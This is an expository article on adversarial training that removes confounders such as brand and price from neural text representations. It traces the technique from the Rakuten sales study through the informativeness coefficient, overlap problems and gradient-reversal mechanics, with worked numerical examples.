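# Adversarial training to remove confounding information from neural text representations

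## Predicting an outcome from text without relying on a confounder

Adversarial training to remove confounding information is a technique in natural language processing. An analyst trains a neural network to use text to predict an outcome, such as how well a product sells, while also training it to discard information about a confounder, such as the product's brand. The analyst then looks at which words the network relied on. Analysts have used this technique to select words since 2017.

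Sellers on Rakuten, a large Japanese online marketplace, have little control over what customers write in reviews, but they can rewrite their own product descriptions to try to increase sales. In *Predicting Sales from the Language of Product Descriptions*, Pryzant, Chung and Jurafsky (2017) looked for phrases that would help a seller regardless of the product. They collected 93,591 descriptions of chocolate and health products from Rakuten, together with prices, vendors and sales.

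Looking for words that are common in the descriptions of items that sell well can turn up phrases that wouldn't raise sales if another seller copied them. The paper's example is "free shipping!", which appears in many descriptions. Those listings may well sell better, but because shoppers like the lower price. A seller who adds the phrase to her description and still charges for delivery gains nothing. Similarly, "The quality you know and love from Daison" works only for Daison.

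Wording might still matter after accounting for brand and price. Pryzant and colleagues give two Rakuten descriptions of the same Royce chocolate. The first describes it as a standard souvenir of Hokkaido, mentions that the pieces are individually packaged to keep hands clean, and adds that the staff recommend it. The second lists the nuts and explains the refrigerated delivery. Customers preferred the first. Since the chocolate was identical, the product cannot explain this preference, but the vendor or the price might.

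### Outcome, confounder and lexicon

The outcome, Y, is whatever the analyst wants to predict or explain from the text. In the Rakuten data, Y was the logarithm of an item's sales.

Brand and price are confounders, written C. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) defines confounders as variables that influence both a potential cause and its potential effect. In the paper's example, a person's occupation may affect both how likely they are to smoke and how long they live, so a plain comparison of smokers with non-smokers mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of occupation. In the seller's problem, wording takes the place of smoking, and brand is a confounder because a famous brand has both its own house style and loyal buyers.

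Suppose a famous brand has 100 listings that each sell 50 units a month, and an obscure brand has 100 listings that each sell 10. The word "handmade" appears in 80 of the famous brand's listings and 20 of the obscure brand's. Listings with the word then average 42 units a month, and listings without it average 18. The word seems to more than double sales, even though it makes no difference within either brand.

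In *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science*, Pryzant, Shen and colleagues (2018) turned the seller's question into a general task: select a set of words, the lexicon L, that is related to the outcome Y but not to the confounder C. They suggest that "luxury" and "bargain" would both fail because each may raise sales but also reflects the price. They score a lexicon with an informativeness coefficient, which measures how much the words improve a prediction of Y that already takes C into account.

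### Why standard tools select brand names

Older word-selection tools give every word a score and keep the highest-scoring words. The odds ratio compares two groups of text, such as the best-selling and worst-selling descriptions. If a word has probability p in the first group and q in the second, its score is [p/(1−p)] / [q/(1−q)], and the log-odds ratio is the logarithm of this score. Mutual information measures how much the presence or absence of a word reveals about which group a description came from. Plain regression fits a weight to each word so that the weighted sum is as close as possible to the sales figure. A variant called the lasso caps the total size of the weights, which leaves most of them at zero. None of these methods accounts for the confounder, so a brand name that separates good sellers from bad ones scores highly on all of them.

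The Rakuten results support this. The lasso's ten highest-scoring words for chocolate included a vendor's name, part of a vendor's address and "bargain". Mutual information selected the brand name Royce, and the odds ratio selected Lalala, a product name. All these methods also selected "pecan", and Lalala's pecan chocolate was one of the most popular products on the marketplace. In the 2018 paper, which also covered course descriptions at Stanford University, plain regression's top words for predicting enrolment included "programming", "chemical" and "clinical", which are of no use to a lecturer in a subject such as medieval history. Residualizing regression allows for the confounders by first predicting sales from price and seller, then using the words only to predict what is left over. It still selected "nichiban", the name of a company that makes medical adhesives.

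Simple scores are also noisy. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared Democrats and Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, higher than the 5.4 for forms of "baby", which seems a more informative word. The log-odds ratio favours obscure words because a few uses can change it greatly, while a plain difference in proportions favours very common words such as "the" and "to". One of the paper's corrections divides each log-odds ratio by its estimated standard error, so that words with little data rank lower.

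That helps with chance associations, but the link between a brand name and sales is not due to chance, and more data would only strengthen the evidence for it. Monroe and colleagues held topic fixed by comparing speeches on one topic at a time. A seller could similarly compare only listings of the same product, but would soon run short of them. The chocolate items that Pryzant and colleagues labelled by hand for testing included 924 listings of 186 products, an average of fewer than five per product, even before matching on brand or price.

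### From words to a representation

A neural network can use all the listings together. Its encoder turns a text of any length into a representation, e, which is a single vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). A smaller part, the predictor, uses e to estimate the outcome. The predictor gets information about the description only through e, so researchers who want to keep the brand out of the prediction try to remove information about the brand from e.

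The 2017 encoder was a recurrent network with one layer of attention. It first replaces each word with a vector (of 32 numbers, in this case), then goes through the description in order. At each position i it combines the vector for the current word, xᵢ, with the result from the position before, hᵢ₋₁:

hᵢ = g(U hᵢ₋₁ + W xᵢ)

U and W are grids of adjustable numbers, the same at every position, and g is a simple nonlinear function. The result, hᵢ, is the hidden state at position i. The Rakuten network used long short-term memory (LSTM), a refinement that works better on long texts. Each of its hidden states had 64 numbers. Transformers, the networks used in current language models, have since replaced recurrent networks in most language work.

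A description of 200 words now has 200 hidden states, and attention boils them down to one vector. Each hidden state first receives a score:

sᵢ = v · tanh(W′ hᵢ)

Here v and W′ hold further adjustable numbers, and tanh squashes each value into the range from −1 to 1. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The representation is the weighted average of the hidden states:

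e = Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ

Suppose a text is "staff recommends this" and its words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two thirds of e comes from the hidden state at "staff".

The hidden state at "recommends" already contains some information from "staff", because the network computed it from the previous state, so it would be wrong to say that "staff" itself supplied two thirds. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that a hidden state can include information from as far back as the beginning of the text. Many encoders also run a second pass from the end to the beginning, so every hidden state can reflect the whole description. An attention weight therefore applies to a position, where the hidden state can contain information from other words as well as the one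 at that position. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, went further and disputed whether such weights explain a network's predictions at all.

Attention is optional in the encoder. The 2018 paper also tried one that starts from a count of the words in each text, ignoring their order, and compresses the counts into e with two ordinary network layers.

### A training step

The network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, start out more or less random, so its first predictions are useless. Training improves the predictions a little at a time. The network predicts the sales of some items, and a loss function measures the error as a single number, here the squared difference between predicted and actual log sales.

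The gradient shows, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction. Suppose a model with a single parameter w predicts 2w, the true value is 3, and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2 and the loss is (2 − 3)² = 1. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 3) × 2 = −4, so raising w will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w increases by 0.4 to 1.4, the prediction becomes 2.8, and the loss falls to 0.04. In 2017, Pryzant and colleagues used the same procedure with thousands of parameters, a far smaller step size, and batches of 128 descriptions.

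In a network with several layers, the computer calculates the gradient backwards, from the loss through the predictor and attention layer to the encoder. So the predictor's errors determine how the encoder changes, and after many training steps e contains whatever helps predict sales.

Brand helps a great deal in predicting sales. In the test data, a regression on vendor and product alone explained 57 percent of the variation in log sales for chocolate and 44 percent for health products. Ordinary training therefore pushes the encoder to include that information in e, because it improves the predictions. When Pryzant and colleagues trained their network without protection against confounders, one of its highest-scoring words was "free". To protect against confounders, they added predictors of brand and price to the network and reversed the gradients passed from these predictors back to the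 encoder, so that the encoder changes in the direction that makes brand and price harder to predict.

### Who wants such models

Social scientists want these lexicons in order to study persuasion. The 2018 paper studies which words in a complaint to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bring a timely response, whatever the product, and which words in a course description draw students, whatever the subject. *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (2021) applies the same lexicon task to academic publishing. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) studies narrower questions, such as whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply. For these questions the analyst names the property in advance, whereas a lexicon is meant to reveal properties that nobody had thought of.

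The course-description problem is still open, and *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) uses it as a running example. Wibisono and Wang observe that almost no description recurs word for word across courses, so nobody can estimate the effect of one description against another, and no university would want the same description for every course anyway. They instead look for features of a description that raise enrolment, and consider only those an instructor can change. An instructor can make a description more direct or concrete but can't change the subject of the course, so for text these features are often matters of style rather than content.

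People who build text classifiers have a different reason to remove confounders. A classifier may reach good accuracy by relying on a text's topic or its author's demographic group instead of the features it should use to predict the outcome. It will then make errors or produce unfair results where the old pattern no longer holds. *Topics to Avoid* (2019) addresses confounders of this kind and groups the work on customer behaviour with earlier efforts to remove demographic information from text representations. People building classifiers may never need a word list, since they want the classifier itself.

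Both groups face the same difficulty, because the wording they care about and the confounder sit in one text, often in the same words. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, describe it for product reviews. An analyst who wants the effect of praise on sales has to adjust for the product category, because books and films differ both in how people review them and in how well they sell. But a vector computed from the whole review encodes "loved" and "hated" along with the category, and if it separates positive from negative reviews too well, no comparable pairs are left. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) reports the same trade-off, in which rich vectors remove the variation under study and weak ones leave confounding in. Adversarial training carries the opposite risk of removing the wording of interest along with the confounder. For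 example, if one brand writes more politely than the rest, removing the brand from e may also remove some of the politeness.

The analyst first decides what the words must explain beyond what the confounder already explains, then trains the encoder adversarially against a predictor of the confounder. Next, the analyst trains a new classifier on the representation to test whether it can still predict the confounder. The analyst then ranks the words and, if the ranking uses attention weights, checks whether those weights reflect what the prediction depended on. Finally, the analyst tests the word list on texts not used in training.

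## Deciding what the selected words must explain

In 2018, Pryzant and colleagues introduced the informativeness coefficient, a single score for how much a candidate lexicon's words add to a prediction from the confounder.

### The informativeness coefficient

For a text T, let L(T) be the lexicon words that appear in it. The informativeness coefficient of the lexicon is

I(L) = E[ Var( E[Y | L(T), C] | C ) ]

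The innermost term, E[Y | L(T), C], is the average outcome among texts that have the same lexicon words and the same value of the confounder. With a one-word lexicon and brand as the confounder, each brand has two such averages, one for listings with the word and one for listings without it. Var( … | C ) is the variance of those averages within one brand, so it is zero if the brand's listings sell equally well on average with or without the word. The outer E averages these variances over brands, weighting each brand by its number of listings.

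Comparing the errors of two predictions gives the same number. The law of total variance splits the variance of any quantity into the variance between group averages and the average variance inside the groups. Take the texts that share one value of C and group them by their lexicon words:

Var(Y | C) = Var( E[Y | L(T), C] | C ) + E[ Var(Y | L(T), C) | C ]

Averaging over C turns the first term on the right into I(L), so

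I(L) = E[ Var(Y | C) ] − E[ Var(Y | L(T), C) ]

A variance is the average squared distance from a mean, and the mean is the prediction with the smallest squared error. The equation can therefore be rewritten as

I(L) = E[ (Y − E[Y | C])² ] − E[ (Y − E[Y | C, L(T)])² ]

This is the error of the best prediction from the confounder alone, minus the error of the best prediction from the confounder and the lexicon words together.

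Pryzant and colleagues printed this last equation with its two terms reversed, which would give every useful lexicon a negative score. *Interpretable Neural Architectures for Attributing an Ad's Performance to its Writing Style* (Pryzant, Sone and Basu, 2018), a study of search advertisements, repeats the mistake. The error did not affect the results. The 2018 lexicon evaluation subtracts in the right order, and the scores in the advertising study are positive, as they should be.

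The same researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy for categorical outcomes, such as whether a complaint received a timely response. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The lowest cross-entropy a model can reach from C is the conditional entropy H(Y | C). With the best possible models, adding L(T) reduces cross-entropy by H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, L(T)), which is the conditional mutual information between the outcome and the lexicon words given the confounder.

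In practice, analysts only estimate these quantities, because the regressions they fit are not the best possible models. The regression on the confounder matters most. If sales fall steeply at first as price rises and then level off, but the analyst fits a straight line, a word like "bargain" can look informative because it makes up for the poor fit.

### A worked example

Suppose premium and cheap brands are equally common, and 80 percent of premium listings and 20 percent of cheap ones sell well. Y is 1 if a listing sells well and 0 otherwise. The word "luxury" appears in 90 percent of premium listings and 10 percent of cheap ones, and has no effect on sales. A polite phrase appears in half of each brand's listings. Listings with the phrase are 10 percentage points more likely to sell well than the brand's average, and listings without it are 10 points less likely.

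An analyst who ignores brand finds that listings with "luxury" sell well 74 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and listings without it 26 percent of the time. Half of all listings have the word, so the overall average is 0.5. Each group's average differs from it by 0.24, and the variance between the groups is 0.24² = 0.0576. For the polite phrase, the averages are 60 and 40 percent, and the variance is 0.1² = 0.01.

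Listings sell well 80 percent of the time in the premium brand and 20 percent of the time in the cheap brand, with or without "luxury", so I(L) for "luxury" is zero. The polite phrase still makes a difference within each brand. Listings with it sell well 90 percent of the time in the premium brand, compared with 70 percent without it, and the corresponding rates in the cheap brand are 30 and 10 percent, so I(L) for the phrase is again 0.01.

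| Wording | Variance explained, ignoring brand | Variance explained within brands, I(L) |
|---|---|---|
| "luxury" | 0.0576 | 0 |
| polite phrase | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The prediction errors are consistent with this. Predicting from brand alone gives an error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each brand. Adding whether the phrase is present lowers the average error to 0.15, because the error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for half the listings and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the other half.

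### What a high score means

I(L) can only be used to compare lexicons of equal size, because adding words never lowers it. Adding "luxury" to the polite phrase, for example, leaves the score at 0.01, since the best prediction doesn't have to use every word. A lexicon containing the whole vocabulary therefore scores at least as high as any other. When the lexicon's size is fixed, however, "luxury" takes a place that a more useful word could have filled.

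This also means the formula is looser than the stated aim of finding words unrelated to the confounder. A word could be far more common in premium listings and still score well if it also makes a difference within each brand. Pryzant and colleagues separately report the association between the chosen words and the confounders.

A word's score depends on how common it is as well as on how much it matters. If a share p of a brand's listings contain a word, and the word changes the average outcome by d, that brand contributes p(1 − p)d² to the score. For the polite phrase this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01. A phrase with the same effect that appears in 1 percent of listings scores about 0.0004. Yet a seller would gain as much from adding the rare phrase, and might gain more, since fewer competitors use it.

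Because the differences are squared, words that drive customers away score as highly as words that attract them. In the advertising study, Pryzant and colleagues therefore multiplied I(L) by the average log-odds of the desired outcome in ads containing each word. Those log-odds don't adjust for the confounder. In the listings above, they would be 1.05 for "luxury" and 0.41 for the polite phrase, so adding "luxury" to a lexicon would raise its score. The problem hardly arises in the advertising data, because the researchers chose pairs of ads with the same landing page and targeting, one with a very high click rate and one with a very low one.

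### When the words can be said to cause the outcome

Advising a seller to use a phrase requires a causal claim. In an appendix, Pryzant and colleagues use the potential outcomes framework to describe when I(L) supports one. Y(t) is the outcome a case would have if its text were t, and the effect of replacing text t with t′ is Y(t′) − Y(t). The analyst can observe only one of these outcomes for a case at any one time, so estimating the effect requires assumptions.

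Every confounder must be recorded. Among listings with the same recorded brand and price, the choice of text must be unrelated to how well a listing would sell with any given text. If careful writers also ship faster, and nobody recorded shipping times, the analysis will attribute the effect of fast delivery to careful wording.

The wording must also vary enough at each value of C, a condition statisticians call overlap or positivity. Suppose every Daison listing has the slogan about Daison quality and no other listing does. The slogan then never varies within a brand, so I(L) is zero whether or not the slogan affects sales. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a phrase has no effect or that the data contain no comparison that could reveal one.

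The 2018 datasets differ greatly in how many examples share the same recorded attributes. The 189,486 complaints fall under 18 financial products and 131 types of issue, which allow 2,358 combinations. The average is about 80 complaints per combination, and higher among those that occur, because many never do. The 141,753 course offerings have more than 3.2 million possible combinations of subject, level, number of requirements met, final exam and meeting days, even before counting start time. Almost no two courses match on everything, so the comparison depends on a regression to extrapolate from one kind of course to another.

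The appendix adds a constant-effect assumption, Y(t) = f_c(t) + ε, under which swapping one text for another changes the outcome by the same amount for every case with the same confounders. In the paper's example, replacing "homework" with "eating" would always have the same effect on enrolment in otherwise similar courses. Under all these assumptions, the coefficient equals the variation in the outcome that the text causes.

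A constant effect is plausible for log sales but hardly possible for a yes-or-no outcome. In the worked example, the polite phrase raises the premium brand's chance of good sales from 70 to 90 percent, so it changes the result for at least a fifth of listings but not for others. If the phrase appears half the time, the result for each listing it affects has a variance of 0.25. If no other wording matters, the text therefore causes variation of at least 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, five times the coefficient. Averaging hides the differences between cases, so the coefficient could be zero if a phrase pleased half of all shoppers and annoyed the other half equally. For yes-or-no outcomes such as a timely response, the coefficient is better treated as a lower limit on the variation the text causes.

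The causal claim in the appendix also covers only the complete text, where L(T) = T. A shorter lexicon can score well because its words appear alongside other wording that affects the outcome. If sellers who write politely also list the ingredients, and customers care only about the ingredients, the polite phrase still gets a positive score. In the advertising study, Pryzant and colleagues describe I(L) as a measure of a lexicon's causal effects, which is a stronger claim than the appendix supports.

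### Choosing the variables to control for

Brand is a sensible control because it comes before the text and influences both wording and sales. Keith and colleagues give the general rule, the backdoor criterion. The controls must block every route by which something else could link the treatment (here, the wording) to the outcome, and must not include any consequence of the treatment.

Controlling for a consequence of the wording can hide the wording's real effect. Suppose a polite phrase leads more shoppers to save a listing as a favourite, and the number of saves fully accounts for the extra sales. Among listings with the same number of saves, the phrase makes no difference to sales, so an analyst who controls for saves gets a coefficient of zero for the phrase even though it increases sales. A variable like saves, which lies on the causal path from the phrase to sales, is called a mediator.

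It can also create an effect that doesn't exist. Keith and colleagues repeat an example in which a college gives scholarships only to students with unusual musical talent or high grades. Talent and grades are unrelated in the general population, but a scholarship holder with no musical talent almost certainly has high grades. The scholarship is a collider, a variable that two others influence, and looking only at scholarship holders makes talent and grades correlated.

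A marketplace could produce the same pattern. Suppose it features any listing that has either a polite description or a large advertising budget. Half of all listings are polite, half have large budgets, and the two are unrelated. A large budget raises the chance of good sales from 40 to 60 percent, while politeness has no effect. Half of the polite featured listings have large budgets, so polite featured listings sell well 50 percent of the time. Featured listings without polite descriptions must all have large budgets, so they sell well 60 percent of the time. An analyst who controls for featuring but has no record of budgets will conclude that politeness lowers the chance of good sales by ten percentage points.

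Controlling only for variables that were set before the text was written avoids most of these errors. Price can be difficult to classify. It is a confounder if the seller set it before writing the description, but a seller may also raise the price in response to a new description attracting customers.

Variables computed from the text need a different check. If the analyst controls for the full text, the lexicon words add no information, so I(L) is zero for every lexicon. Similarly, controlling for a politeness score computed from each description leaves polite phrases with little to add. But a product category inferred from the text may be a good control, because it reflects what the seller is selling and contains little information about how polite the description is.

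The way an analyst represents the text can even reverse a finding. Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, reanalysed 75,324 posts on the Chinese social network Weibo to see whether users who have had a post censored face more censorship afterwards. A post's content is a confounder because it affects both whether the authorities remove the post and what its author is likely to write next. Imai and Nakamura estimated that earlier censorship increased later censorship when they used internal representations from the language model Llama 3. The same estimation procedure found a decrease when they used vectors from Sentence-BERT, an older sentence encoder.

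### When the text leaves nothing to compare

To measure the effect of one phrase alone, an analyst has to hold the rest of the text fixed. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) calls this the isolated effect of the phrase. The natural effect also includes the effects of language that usually appears alongside the phrase. A seller who adds one phrase needs to know its isolated effect, but estimating it requires controlling for the rest of the text, which tends to make overlap fail.

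Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider an analyst who controls for the whole text of polite and rude emails. The full text always shows whether an email is polite, so the probability of politeness given the text is 0 or 1, which violates overlap. They call the violation "apparent" because the analyst does not have to control for everything in the text. Wording that reveals only the tone is not a confounder, and discarding it can make polite and rude emails comparable again.

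The better the representation predicts the treatment, the more severely overlap fails. Neubrander and colleagues prove that if the best possible classifier makes errors on a share R of texts, then at most R/α of the texts can have a treatment probability between α and 1 − α. Even the best classifier misclassifies each text in that range with probability at least α, so if more than R/α of the texts were in the range, the error rate would exceed R. With an error rate of 1 percent, for example, at most 10 percent of texts can have a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

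In the worked example, brand predicts "luxury" with 10 percent error, and controlling for brand gives the right answer. A vector that predicts the word with 1 percent error must contain more than the brand, and probably contains the word itself. Neubrander and colleagues use this comparison in their theory, but with real texts nobody knows how well the true confounders would predict the treatment.

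Their remedy for treatments defined by specific words is to delete or mask those words before building the representation. When they controlled for the unmasked text, 99.98 percent of simulated documents had a treatment probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Deleting the words reduced this to 1.7 percent. The true effect was 0.5, and the average error of the estimates was about 0.009 after deletion, compared with 0.110 without any control.

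Using LEACE to remove the treatment from the representation was no better than having no control. LEACE edits vectors so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen property from them. Overlap became almost perfect, but the average error went back to 0.110. Confounders predict the treatment by definition, so erasing everything that predicts it erases them too. In the seller's case, an analyst who removed everything that predicts "luxury" would also remove the brand.

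*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* seems to report the opposite. Its method predicts each number in a text's vector from the treatment, subtracts the prediction, and controls for what is left, which greatly reduced the errors in the paper's tests. However, the paper simulated the outcomes from the vectors left after this subtraction, so the removed information could not have been a confounder. It also generated the treated and untreated texts from the same originals, which balances much of the other content. The tests show that the method works when the subtraction can remove little confounding information, but a seller's existing listings are more like the situation in which LEACE failed.

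Researchers disagree about whether a representation should learn to predict the treatment. Gui and Veitch train it to do so, so that the network does not discard confounders. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue against this because a representation that predicts the treatment as well as possible will determine it. They train the representation to predict only the outcome and estimate treatment probabilities afterwards. They also require that the treatment and the confounding features be separable. In their study of political candidates' biographies, for example, it must be possible to imagine the same biography with and without military service.

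Neubrander and colleagues' results support part of each argument. On Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, Gui and Veitch's method left only 2 to 6 percent of texts with a treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9. An older method that trained only on the outcome corrected little or none of the confounding. Masking the sentiment words while still training the network to predict the treatment did better than both methods in most settings. Neubrander and colleagues did not compare masking with Imai and Nakamura's method, so the disagreement is unresolved.

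Overlap can fail in a sample even when there is plenty of overlap given the true confounder. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, simulated this case with a treatment that depended on a single hidden confounder. The analyst was given many sparse, noisy indicators of the confounder, similar to the words in a text. The estimated treatment probabilities moved closer to 0 and 1 as the number of indicators grew. Zhang and Cai therefore select a small set of words to control for, then test whether the errors in predicting the treatment and the outcome are still related. Under their assumptions, related errors show that the selected words are not enough, though the words may be insufficient even if the test finds no relationship.

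An analyst can also estimate how much a poor control could matter. Lin and colleagues calculate a robustness value, |τ| / (σν), where τ is the estimated effect, σ² is the squared error in predicting the outcome, and ν² increases as treatment probabilities approach 0 or 1. The higher the value, the more important the information missing from the representation would have to be to reverse the sign of the effect. They tested their method on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, using a clinical trial for the true difference between the drugs. Most representations of the posts gave an estimate with the right sign, but every confidence interval included zero.

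The choice of control also affects the result for the complaints. Neubrander and colleagues used 8,000 complaints from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to test whether hedging, or using tentative rather than confident words, affects the chance of a timely response. Hedged complaints were 3.3 percentage points less likely to get one. The older method, which trains only on the outcome, reduced the gap to 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Masking the hedging words reduced it to 0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 2.3. With masking, every complaint had a probability of being hedged between 0.1 and 0.9. An analyst using the older method would advise people to complain more confidently, but the masked estimate provides no evidence that this helps.

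## Training an encoder against a predictor of the confounder

After an analyst chooses the outcome and the confounders, adversarial training adds a second predictor, the adversary, to the network. The adversary estimates the confounder C from the representation e. Each training step improves the adversary and changes the encoder to make C harder to predict.

### Origins in domain adaptation

The technique comes from domain adaptation, in which researchers train a model on one kind of data and use it on another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) had labelled images of handwritten digits and wanted a network to read unlabelled images of digits laid over patches of colour photographs. They added a classifier that predicted which set an image came from, and trained the encoder to make the two sets indistinguishable to the classifier. Accuracy on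 the photographic digits rose from 57 to 81 percent, compared with 99 percent for a network trained on labelled examples of them. The method did not help a network trained on handwritten digits to read house numbers in street photographs.

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) applied adversarial training to Amazon reviews. They trained a network to separate good reviews from bad ones for one type of product, such as books, and tested it on another, such as kitchen appliances. Adding the adversary raised accuracy in nine of the twelve pairings of product types, but the gain exceeded half a percentage point in only one.

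Product type in that experiment is like brand in the seller's problem, because each affects the wording and the analyst wants predictions that don't depend on it. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach from two domains to any recorded attribute, including attributes with many values.

### Two objectives and one gradient reversal

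Let L_Y be the loss for predicting the outcome and L_C the adversary's loss for predicting the confounder. The adversary's parameters change to minimise

L_C

while the encoder's parameters change to minimise

L_Y − λ L_C

The analyst chooses λ, a positive number that sets the weight on hiding the confounder in the encoder's objective. The outcome predictor minimises L_Y as usual. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used this pair of objectives on tweets, with the author's race, gender or age in place of the brand.

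If μ is the learning rate (the step size), each parameter θ of the encoder changes according to

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_Y/∂θ − λ ∂L_C/∂θ)

and each parameter ψ of the adversary according to

ψ ← ψ − μ ∂L_C/∂ψ

Standard software minimises one loss for a whole network, so it can't apply these two rules directly. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between e and the adversary. On the forward pass, when the network makes its predictions, the layer leaves e unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before the gradient reaches the encoder. The software can then minimise L_Y + L_C. The adversary still improves, because its own parameters get their gradient before the reversal.

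Anyone implementing this should check the signs, because Ganin and colleagues print one version of the combined loss with both a minus sign and a reversal layer. Taken literally, that formula would train the adversary to predict badly and the encoder to reveal the domain, though their update rules are correct.

Suppose that, for one encoder parameter, the gradient of the outcome loss is 0.30, the gradient of the adversary's loss is 0.50, and the learning rate is 0.1. Both gradients are positive, so lowering the parameter would improve the predictions of both sales and brand. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, and the parameter changes by −0.1 × (−0.20) = +0.02. This raises the adversary's loss by about 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.010 and the outcome loss by about 0.006.

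With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, and the parameter falls by 0.005. The sales prediction improves slightly, but so does the brand prediction. The update changes direction at λ = 0.6, where the two gradients cancel. Without any reversal, they would add to 0.80 and the parameter would fall by 0.08, moving the encoder strongly towards including the brand.

The aims don't always conflict. If the outcome gradient were −0.30 instead, raising the parameter would improve the sales prediction and worsen the brand prediction. With λ = 1, the parameter would rise by 0.08.

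### The Rakuten network

In the 2017 network that Pryzant and colleagues built for Rakuten, each description passes through the LSTM and the attention layer to produce a representation of 64 numbers. Three small networks, or heads, take that representation as their input. The sales head's loss is the squared error in log sales. The brand head gives a probability for every vendor, and its loss is the cross-entropy. The price head and its loss work the same way, with two classes of price. There was no head for the product, because only the hand-labelled test items had product identities.

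On the backward pass, reversal layers multiply the gradients from the brand and price heads by −1, so λ is 1 for both. The reversed gradients then reach the attention layer, the LSTM and the word vectors, along with the ordinary gradient from the sales head.

The reversed gradient also changes the attention weights. If the hidden state at "Daison" identifies the brand, the gradient can lower the score at that position, so that the word contributes less to e. Pryzant and colleagues hoped that the network would learn to attend to words unrelated to the confounders, but the objective does not require this. The network could instead keep a high weight on "Daison" and change the hidden state there so that it no longer identifies the brand but still contains information from nearby words.

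The brand head's task was also hard because the chocolate data contained 32,104 listings from 1,373 vendors, or about 23 per vendor. The adversary may have had too few examples from small vendors to learn their house styles, and the encoder would then have had little pressure to remove those styles.

### The 2018 Adversarial Selector

Pryzant and colleagues generalised the design in 2018 and named it the Adversarial Selector. It has a head for each outcome and each confounder, so the network for complaints had heads for the financial product and the type of issue, and the one for course descriptions had heads for six attributes. The encoder's loss is the total outcome loss minus the total confounder loss, so λ is again 1.

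One form uses an LSTM and attention, like the Rakuten network. The other compresses t, the counts of the 10,000 commonest words, in two layers:

h = ReLU(W₁ t)

e = ReLU(W₂ h)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This form has no attention weights, so the analyst has to rank words by the size of their weights in W₁.

The researchers chose the size of e separately for each dataset, and the word-count form ended up with far smaller representations.

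| Dataset | Numbers in e, attention form | Numbers in e, word-count form |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 256 | 1 |
| Course descriptions | 64 | 16 |
| Rakuten health products | 30 | 4 |

A representation of one number can hold much less information about the type of issue than one of 256 numbers, with or without an adversary. So when the word-count form selects words unrelated to the confounder, the small representation may be part of the reason.

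### What perfect training would achieve

Xie and colleagues worked out what would happen with unlimited data, training time and network capacity. For any given encoder, the best possible adversary outputs the true probability of each brand given e. Its average loss is then the conditional entropy H(C | e), the uncertainty about the brand that remains once e is known. If the outcome is also categorical, the encoder minimises

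H(Y | e) − λ H(C | e)

H(C | e) can't exceed H(C), the uncertainty about the brand before seeing e, and it equals H(C) only when e is independent of the brand. In that case, no classifier can predict the brand from e better than by guessing from how common each brand is.

If the outcome and the confounder are unrelated, the encoder can reach the best value of both terms. Xie and colleagues give the example of recognising faces in photographs, where the direction of the light is unrelated to who is in the picture. Brand and sales are related, so the encoder has to trade one term against the other, and λ sets the balance. Suppose one brand's text is more polite than the others', and including politeness in e lowers the outcome loss by 0.05 and the adversary's loss by 0.08. The encoder does better by keeping politeness when λ = 0.5, because the penalty is only 0.04, but by dropping it when λ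 = 1, because the penalty rises to 0.08. So even perfect training leaves some information about the brand in e if that information is useful enough and λ is low.

### Why real training falls short

An adversary can detect only the patterns that its design allows. Suppose e consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. A listing is from the premium brand exactly when the two numbers match. An adversary that uses only a weighted sum of these numbers can do no better than give every listing a 50 percent chance of being premium. Its loss is as high as if e contained no information about the brand, yet an adversary with a hidden layer could identify the brand every time.

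The adversary can also lag behind the encoder, since both change at every step. Suppose the adversary's loss is a × b, where a is an encoder parameter and b is an adversary parameter. With a learning rate of μ, each step changes b by −μa and a by +μb. The solution is a = b = 0, but each step multiplies a² + b² by 1 + μ², so the parameters circle the solution and drift away from it. When μ = 0.1, a² + b² grows by 1 percent per step. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, found similar circling in a small linear network.

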